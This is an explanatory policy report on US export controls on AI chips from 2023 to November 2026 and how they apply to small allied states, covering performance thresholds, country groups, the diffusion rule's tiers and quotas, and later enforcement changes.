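# Small allied states under US export controls on AI chips

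## What is controlled, and what counts as a small allied state

US export controls on AI chips govern who outside the country may buy the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS began in October 2022 with controls on sales to China, extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries a year later, and in January 2025 put every country into one of three tiers. BIS adopted nearly all of these rules because of China, but they also bind countries on good terms with the United States, many of which have no chip industry of their own.

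An AI chip is a data-centre processor fast enough to fall under the controls, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. They then use more chips to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Demand has risen steeply, and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, cite an estimate that the computing power behind the leading models doubles about every six months. A country that cannot buy the chips has to rent time in someone else's data centre or go without.

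Very few firms supply AI chips. According to *The Compute Hierarchy*, by the research group TRENDS, the American company Nvidia has an estimated 88 per cent of the world market for graphics processors used in AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced chips of all kinds. TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia designs, so a buyer in Riyadh or Copenhagen can receive an Nvidia chip that has never been in the United States.

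### How US law reaches a chip from Taiwan

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips made abroad. If a foreign factory makes a chip directly from certain American technology or software, or with essential equipment that is itself a product of American technology, US law can treat the chip much like an export from the United States. TSMC's advanced production lines use American machinery, and chip designers everywhere use American software, so the rule clearly covers Nvidia's AI chips.

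Whether the rule applies to a sale depends on the destination and the buyer. At first BIS applied this part of the rule only to China and Macau. In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added the countries on three of BIS's standing lists. It also covered sales anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

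A contract manufacturer may not know exactly what a customer's design can do, so BIS gave manufacturers a warning sign. It applies to chips that have more than 50 billion transistors and use high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses this memory. A manufacturer that knows a chip ordered for a listed destination has both features should presume that it needs a licence, unless it can establish that the chip falls below the limits.

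### Total processing performance

Those limits rest on a number that BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists largely of these steps. Data sheets usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

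Nvidia advertises that the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. BIS counts only the performance without the shortcut, which is half as much, or about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit calculation gives the same TPP, because the chip does twice as many operations and each counts half as much. When different bit lengths give different scores, BIS uses the highest.

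A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The control also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, excluding circuitry made with older transistor designs. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise get round the TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller chips. It also created an exception for a range of weaker data-centre chips, which let sellers ship them to the Gulf or Vietnam without a licence and to China after giving notice.

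TPP also measures whole shipments. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. Licence applicants must state the total and attach a purchase order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. BIS later used the same unit to set quotas for whole countries.

### When a seller needs a licence

An export licence is BIS's permission for one sale, or a set of sales, to a named buyer abroad. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The first two settle most cases, since a seller can look up the item's classification and see whether the destination requires a licence for it. But as the training site Learn Export Compliance explains in *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, a seller who finds no requirement there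 must still check the buyer and the purpose. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the body of law that BIS administers.)

**Example: one order, three buyers.** Under the October 2023 rule, a supplier has 500 H100s to sell.

A Danish university wants the chips for a laboratory in Copenhagen. Denmark is not a listed destination and the buyer raises no concern, so the supplier can ship them without a licence.

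A Saudi company wants AI chips for a data centre in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia is a listed destination, so the supplier must apply for an export licence. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval.

Suppose the Danish subsidiary of a Beijing cloud company wants AI chips for a data centre outside Copenhagen. A supplier that knows who owns the buyer needs a licence, even though the chips would never leave Denmark. If the same company asked for delivery in Riyadh instead, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

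BIS justified the ownership test by citing public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The test did not cover Chinese customers who rented time on chips owned by a Malaysian or Emirati company. In 2023, BIS only asked cloud providers and others for comments on such rentals.

A presumption of approval is much better than a ban, but it still restricts trade. Unlike the Danish university, the Saudi buyer in the example has to submit its name, order and plans to a foreign government and wait for an answer.

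### The Country Groups and the map of October 2023

BIS keeps its standing lists of countries in a table of Country Groups. Group A holds partners. Most of its columns record membership of international arrangements against the spread of weapons, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. Column A:5 lists the closest partners, and A:6 lists a second tier. Group D holds countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. A country can be in both groups or neither.

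The October 2023 rule required a licence for AI chips going to any country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, was exempt because it was in both D:4 and A:6. The table shows the result for the relevant states, using the groups listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) as of 1 January 2024.

| State | Country Group | Licence for an H100, October 2023 rule |
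|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Finland, Sweden | A:5 | No |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | A:5 | No |
| Malta | A:6 | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | No |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Neither A nor D | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | D:4 | Yes, presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes, presumption of approval |
| China | D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Yes, presumption of denial |

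The "no" in the last column assumes a buyer without a parent company in China or another embargoed country.

BIS did not draw up these groups with AI in mind. According to Learn Export Compliance, they are mainly used to show whether an exception to a licence requirement is available for a country. The Gulf states were in D:4 over missile technology years before they were seen as sites for AI data centres. BIS said it used the lists in 2023 because chips might be diverted from these countries to buyers in China, particularly where there were commercial and research ties in AI. The lists are a fairly crude guide to diversion, since the requirement covered Oman but not Singapore or Malaysia, which are both large trading centres for electronics.

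The groups can also change. In August 2026, a later version of the table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, showed the United Arab Emirates in group A and no longer in group D. The other five Gulf states and Vietnam were still in D.

### Which states are small and allied

US export law has no category called "ally", and the phrase "small allied state" covers at least three different relationships with Washington.

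Denmark, Norway, Iceland and the Baltic states are members of NATO, whose treaty commits the United States to their defence. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

The Gulf states, Thailand and Singapore have other security ties. Bahrain and Qatar host major American bases, Thailand is an ally under a treaty from the 1950s, and Singapore lets US forces use its facilities but is not a treaty ally.

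Malaysia and Indonesia are non-aligned. They trade with the United States, and their militaries sometimes train with it, but they also have close relations with China. *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes Malaysia's policy as hedging between the two superpowers. Vietnam's position is closer to Malaysia's and Indonesia's than to that of the other countries.

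"Small" needs the same caution, since Indonesia has more than 280 million people and Saudi Arabia is larger by area than any country in the European Union. Both are in the same position as Iceland in the AI chip market because they buy chips, do not make them, and have little leverage to get better terms.

Security ties were a poor guide to which countries' buyers needed licences under the October 2023 controls. Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Thailand were all US "major non-NATO allies" at the time. Buyers in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar needed licences, while buyers in Thailand, and in non-aligned Malaysia and Indonesia, did not.

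### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Many of these governments say they want "sovereign" computing power, but they do not all mean the same thing. Hawkins and colleagues, at Oxford, Aalto University and the Tech Policy Design Institute, break compute sovereignty down into three questions: how much AI computing power is on the country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the firms that make the chips are. This report calls these territory, operator and chip maker.

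One study examined nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. It counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips, as ITPro reported in *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to running models, not training them.

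American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres on their own soil run by their own companies. Nvidia made most of the chips.

The count omits smaller local cloud companies, as the researchers acknowledge, and any national supercomputer outside the nine companies' clouds. These omissions matter for small states in particular, and the count probably understates what a country like Denmark controls. A different method still gives a similar picture. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by value of investment, which the paper offers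 as an initial estimate from public data.

The nationality of a data centre's operator matters even when the building is on domestic soil, because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they do business. The US CLOUD Act obliges American providers to hand over data under their control even when it is stored abroad, and Chinese law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* notes that a government could also use this jurisdiction to make operators keep records and enforce rules in data centres overseas. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a review by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that "sovereign" AI products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others can increase domestic control but often shift a customer's dependence rather than remove it.

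Hawkins and colleagues do not rank the three levels. Which one matters most depends on a government's goals, and each has drawbacks. Attracting data centres to home territory makes supply more secure, for example, but uses electricity, water and land. Brookings (2026) doubts that any country can control the whole chain, from minerals to finished models, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying dependencies, then spreading them across more suppliers and partners.

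Export controls apply first to the chip maker. A state may have the land, the power and a national company to run the chips, but its purchase can still depend on BIS approval. Apart from China, no state in the table above has a domestic maker of chips in the H100's class.

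## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule took effect that day and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule before then.

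Under the October 2023 rule, a seller could ship AI chips to most countries without a licence. The diffusion rule required a licence for every destination, and BIS then wrote exceptions for the sales it did not want to delay. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide, so that US law would cover an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Iceland.

The rule grew out of BIS's experience with licences for the Gulf. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the United States approved some chip sales to the United Arab Emirates only after months of talks, in which the Emirati company G42 agreed to drop its Chinese investments and remove its Huawei equipment. Officials thought this process was too slow to repeat for each country and wanted a standard procedure with published limits.

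### The three tiers

The first tier had eighteen members besides the United States. Twelve were in Europe: Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A buyer in the first tier could order any number of AI chips without a licence if its headquarters and its ultimate parent's were both in the tier. The buyer also had to certify that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to a company from outside the tier or rent them to one for training a very large model. Sellers had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

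A "very large" model was one trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, which no existing model had reached, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS also required a licence to export such a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) unless the developer had published them.

The third tier consisted of Macau and the roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For this tier, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for orders of any size.

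Every other country fell into the second tier, and the rule does not list them by name. Estimates of the tier's size range from about 120 to about 150 countries, and the higher figure fits better with a world total of roughly 195. The tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members.

| State | Tier | Change from the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | First | Still no licence, but buyers certify how they will use the chips |
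| Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta | Second | Licences and quotas for large orders, where there were none |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Second | Licences and quotas for large orders, where there were none |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Vietnam | Second | No licence for small orders, but a quota on large ones |
| China | Third | None |

The change was partly an improvement for the Gulf states. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected the UAE to welcome the clarity, since its companies had needed a licence for every purchase of controlled AI chips. Iceland and the Baltic states only lost by the change, because BIS had treated them like Denmark in 2023 and now treated them like Saudi Arabia.

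### Four routes to chips for a second-tier buyer

BIS set its limits in TPP, which the table converts into H100s at 15,825 TPP each. At that rate, the limits for national companies equal exact round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose those numbers first and then converted them to TPP.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
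| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Country quota after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | about 100,000 |
| Approved national company, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| Approved national company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
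| Approved global cloud company | 7% of its own total in any one country | depends on the company |

**Small orders.** A buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count against its country's quota. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it had not used up its allowance, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in this category, especially those from universities and hospitals. Gefion, Denmark's national AI supercomputer, would have fitted within the limit, although Danish buyers did not need the exception.

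In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* recommended lowering this limit to around 300 H100s, because a company could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 chips through each. BIS counted the allowance by ultimate parent, so subsidiaries with the same declared owner had to share one, but that would not stop a buyer who hid the common owner.

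Buyers needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the buyer's country reached a quota of 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. The quota was a single total for 2025 to 2027. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. Because licences would generally last one year, a buyer could not easily reserve a share for later. CSIS expected governments to decide which national projects came first, because access was first come, first served.

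A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House said these arrangements covered export controls, clean energy and technology security. The BIS regulations included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list is empty in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulatory text held by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

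A company from any country outside the third tier could apply to become a "National Validated End User" in a particular country. This was the route for a local firm that wanted to own a large data centre. Each approved company had its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027, and several could operate in one country without using any of that country's quota. BIS set the limits to keep these companies' clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

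The conditions were demanding. A company had to:

- meet the security standard that the US government applies to its own most sensitive cloud services, with an outside audit every year
- have no windows in the server core, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from its supply chain
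- report its chips to BIS twice a year, along with a list of its customers
- show that it could check that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

The rule is unclear on whether the company's government also had to reach an arrangement with Washington. The attached guidelines make this a condition of eligibility, but the main text allows for government assurances before approval without requiring them.

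**Approved global cloud companies.** A company headquartered in the first tier could apply to become a "Universal Validated End User". One approval covered data centres in every country outside the third tier, as long as the company told BIS 180 days before it shipped chips to a new site. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

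This route set no fixed limit on the number of chips. A company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could put 70,000 in a single second-tier country, which is more than that country's whole quota. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a report by the US research firm Rhodium Group, describes partnerships with such companies as a way around the quota. But the cloud company would own the chips and rent them to local customers, so the country would gain computing power on its territory but not a national operator.

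Suppose the Estonian state sets up a company to build a data centre near Tallinn with 20,000 H100s. The chips would have a combined TPP of about 316 million. At CSIS's estimate of $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100s, they would cost about $500 million.

Small orders are no use here, because at 1,700 chips a year the company would need almost twelve years.

The centre could apply under the country quota and would take 40 per cent of it. BIS would presume approval as long as it had licensed no more than about 30,000 H100s for other Estonian buyers. Those buyers would have to share the remaining 60 per cent until the end of 2027.

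Approval as a national company would not use up any of the quota, and 20,000 chips are within the limit from the first quarter of 2025. However, four US departments would review the company, and it would have to meet the security conditions before it received any chips. The Estonian government would probably need an agreement with Washington as well.

A global cloud company could also build the centre. To keep 20,000 chips within 7 per cent of its total, it would need the equivalent of at least 286,000 H100s worldwide, which only a few very large firms had in early 2025.

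Moving the project to Helsinki would not help much. Finland was in the first tier, but the Estonian company could not use the first-tier exception there because its headquarters would still be in Tallinn.

The quota covers fewer chips as Nvidia releases faster models, because the limits are fixed in TPP. By CSIS's figures, the quota of 50,000 H100s equals about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. A centre with 20,000 B200s would use 91 per cent of Estonia's quota, and one with 20,000 GB300s would exceed it. The country could still buy the same amount of computing power in fewer, faster chips, so CSIS's description of this as a shrinking quota is slightly misleading. But it would fall further behind the leading companies, whose clusters were growing every year.

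### Why these eighteen

BIS gave two criteria for the first tier. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. BIS listed the members without explaining how any country had met or failed the criteria.

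The criteria do not explain the list very well. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Denmark were all in A:5, BIS's group of closest partners, but only Denmark was in the first tier. Taiwan, Israel and Singapore were all in the lower group, A:6, but only Taiwan was in the first tier. The "ecosystem" criterion might explain why BIS left out Iceland, but BIS included New Zealand and left out Israel and Switzerland, which both have larger AI industries.

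Outside analysts suggested other explanations. In January the Carnegie Endowment sorted the members into Five Eyes intelligence partners, countries with a key role in making AI chips, and close NATO allies. This accounts for Taiwan and New Zealand but does not explain why Spain counted as a closer ally than Poland. CSIS inferred an unofficial "secondary filter", under which Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own. On this view, US officials excluded Eastern European states because they saw them as diversion risks. This explanation is close to the first official criterion, and without a published assessment nobody outside the US government could check it.

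The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) offers a political explanation, describing the eighteen as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China. Lithuania is hard to explain this way, because it let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, lost trade with China as a result, and was still placed in the second tier.

By May, the Carnegie Endowment considered the omissions clear errors. It recommended adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU, including Poland and Portugal, all of which it judged to be low smuggling risks. The European Commission had also protested because the rule divided the single market.

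Rhodium Group and the Carnegie Endowment both criticized the rule because a second-tier country could double its quota but could not move to the first tier. So if BIS had left Poland out of the first tier because of weak enforcement, better enforcement would have earned Poland more chips but not the same treatment as Germany.

### The case for and against the tiers

The main argument for covering the whole world was that smuggling moves to countries without controls. BIS pointed, as it had in 2023, to Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Carnegie Endowment supported the idea of tiers for the same reason, despite the errors it listed. After BIS imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Carnegie expected new controls there to push it on to India or Latin America. A worldwide licence requirement leaves smugglers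 no uncontrolled country to move to. Quotas might help too, because a country with a limited supply has a reason to keep its chips out of China. Hmaidi and Chang make this point in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, written for MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted to control where companies train the most powerful models. US officials expected the next generation of models to make it easier to build weapons or attack computer systems. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, so BIS wanted the largest clusters in places where theft and diversion were least likely. In the agency's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training "in the United States and closely allied countries".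 BIS added that slower diffusion would give officials time to study each generation of models before the next one spread.

Defenders could also point out that the rule barely restricted the use of AI. A company in Malta could still rent chips remotely to run a model, or pay to use a model on its developer's own machines. A company like G42 could obtain large numbers of chips by meeting the rule's conditions for keeping them secure.

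These arguments support licences and inspections better than they support the particular numbers. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Iceland, with about 400,000, and a country with a smuggling problem had the same quota as one without. The Carnegie Endowment wanted a higher limit for India. It also thought the 7 per cent limit did little for national security, given the 25 per cent limit and the security conditions.

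Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) objects to the whole approach, calling the result an artificial scarcity in which a few favoured American firms would hand out chips to about 150 countries. Brookings expected those firms to reach 7 per cent in each of three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and so use up 21 of their 25 per cent, leaving very little for small countries. The argument assumes that cloud companies would want to fill their allowance, as some clearly did. According to CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 per cent limit.

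Brookings also predicted that second-tier countries would turn to other suppliers, especially Chinese ones, and that American firms would lose the revenue that funds their next chips. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied against the rule on similar grounds. The Carnegie Endowment considered some of this opposition self-serving, since the rule limited what the companies could sell, but thought the concern about China was serious.

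That worry was justified in 2025 only if China had chips to sell. The Carnegie Endowment reported in January that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips. CSIS cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025. American companies and laboratories were on course to install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them much faster. Hmaidi and Chang concluded that other countries would have to follow American rules until China or someone else could supply high-end chips. Brookings may still be right in the longer term, since a quota gives a country good reason to look for a second supplier before one exists.

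CSIS worried less that second-tier countries would move to China than that they would slowly drift away from the United States. It imagined them pooling their money to build simpler chips of their own and relying on open models, which anyone can download and many of which come from China. It also thought the limits would cause resentment, even though most of these countries were never going to train a leading model, because it saw a large difference between being unlikely to succeed and being forbidden to try.

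Several critics complained that the rule forced countries to take sides. Hmaidi and Chang compared it to the Cold War, when the United States shared nuclear technology only with countries that accepted its conditions. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warned in a statement reported by TechTarget that this pressure could strengthen China's position. The pressure was most direct on companies that wanted national status, because many of them used cheaper Chinese networking equipment and would have had to replace it.

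National companies were also at a disadvantage because American firms such as Microsoft and Google already ran their data centres to similar security standards and would get approval more easily. CSIS pointed out that developers usually borrow heavily to build data centres and need paying customers quickly. A local owner would probably lease the building to an American cloud company rather than wait for approval with empty racks. The rule was meant to keep chips out of Chinese hands, but it would then also have moved data centres in second-tier countries from local to American operators.

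The quotas would have mattered much more to some countries than to others. Hmaidi and Chang thought them high enough to make little difference in Europe in the short run, and the Carnegie Endowment expected them to affect only the few countries able to build very large data centres. For the Baltic states or Iceland, the main harm was probably to their standing as allies. CSIS said Malaysia stood to lose most, with its data-centre capacity on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

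### The announcement of May 2025

The rule had supporters in both parties. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had praised the approach in the Wall Street Journal. Hmaidi and Chang, like CSIS, expected the Trump administration to keep the rule because it fitted the president's "America First" approach. CSIS thought it also gave Washington something to bargain with.

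On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the January 2025 rule. According to *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a note from the American law firm Kirkland & Ellis, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement rule.

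The department gave no date for the replacement and did not describe its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. The formal notice had not appeared when the law firm wrote, so the tiers and quotas were still in the regulations.

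## The rules since May 2025

BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026. For the eighteen months before that, the rule's tiers and quotas stayed in the regulations, but BIS did not enforce them. During that time, the US government imposed a tariff, loosened its controls on China, withdrew one draft rule and reminded exporters that some older requirements still applied. The November 2026 rule then changed which countries' buyers need a licence.

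### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal, BIS published three guidance documents on AI chips. In one, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of export controls. Another covered companies that let Chinese developers train models on American chips, and the last described warning signs of diversion. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, concluded that companies would have to check their customers more carefully. The firm also expected the United States to work on AI with countries that the Biden rule would have limited.

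Most second-tier countries benefited immediately. A supplier could ship 5,000 H100s to Lithuania without a licence, although the regulations still required one. Saudi and Vietnamese buyers gained little, because BIS had stopped enforcing only the requirements the diffusion rule added, and these buyers had needed licences since 2023.

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the press release of May 2025 was a rule and therefore fell under the Congressional Review Act (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress before the rule can take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in force.

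In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, but thought the decision added to the confusion. Exporters to Lithuania had only a press release to rely on, which BIS could have withdrawn far more easily than it could have reissued a repealed rule.

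### The tariff of January 2026

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the chips have to pass an independent test in the United States before they go to China.

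Because the test takes place in the United States, the chips are subject to a new import tariff. In a proclamation of 14 January 2026, President Trump put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of AI chips that includes the H200 and AMD's MI308. He exempted chips imported for data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies or repairs in the United States. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are imported and then re-exported, mostly to China.

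The tariff hardly affects allied buyers. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Copenhagen does not enter the United States, so nobody owes the duty. A Danish buyer could bear some of the cost if a supplier imported H200s into the United States, built them into servers there and exported the servers. The buyer can avoid this by ordering servers built elsewhere.

### The draft of March 2026

In early March 2026, news reports described a draft US rule that would again have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Biden rule.

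BIS had sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February. It withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post on federal rule-making. According to the government's published agenda, the rule would repeal "portions" of the diffusion rule and add "a more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI abroad. The press reports were probably about this rule. A worldwide licence requirement would fit the agenda entry, since BIS planned to repeal only part of the diffusion rule.

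### The notice of 31 May 2026

For the strongest chips, the diffusion rule merged the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China into a new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, suppliers asked whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for H100s.

BIS answered on Sunday with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the licence requirement still applied because it was older than the diffusion rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* names Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where such a buyer would need a licence.

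NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the notice as closing a gap that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier, and reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. BIS called the notice a clarification. If BIS is right, a supplier that sold H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore during that year without a licence broke the law.

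Moving the requirement had also made it stricter. Under the 2023 text, a supplier needed a licence only if it knew about the buyer's Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that a supplier can be liable without that knowledge under the section that now contains the requirement.

BIS let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out that it did not define "bona fide". The notice did not restrict Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

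### How the November 2026 rule came about

By August 2026 the administration was drafting a rule on such rentals, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. BIS announced it on 15 November and filed the text the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

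The BIS (2026) press release credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

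### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removes the worldwide licence requirement, along with the tiers and quotas. BIS also dropped the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two important elements that remain: a licence exception connected with chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

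An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Iceland is therefore still subject to US export law, even though the seller does not need a licence. Washington could restrict Iceland just by adding it to a list. Under the rule, the Secretary of Commerce can name further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### Which countries' buyers need a licence

BIS restored the country-based license requirement of October 2023, which covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It then added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which are in none of those groups. BIS reviews applications for these five case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). That is a weaker assurance than the presumption of approval BIS gave Saudi Arabia in 2023.

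A buyer in the five named countries does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan writes that the exporter has to file monthly reports on these sales. The table compares the new map with the two earlier ones for a buyer with no parent company in an embargoed country.

| State | October 2023 rule | January 2025 tier | Licence for an H100 since 19 November 2026 |
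|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | No licence | First | No |
| Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta | No licence | Second | No |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | No licence | Second | Yes, unless the buyer is American |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Licence | Second | Yes |
| Vietnam | Licence | Second | Yes |
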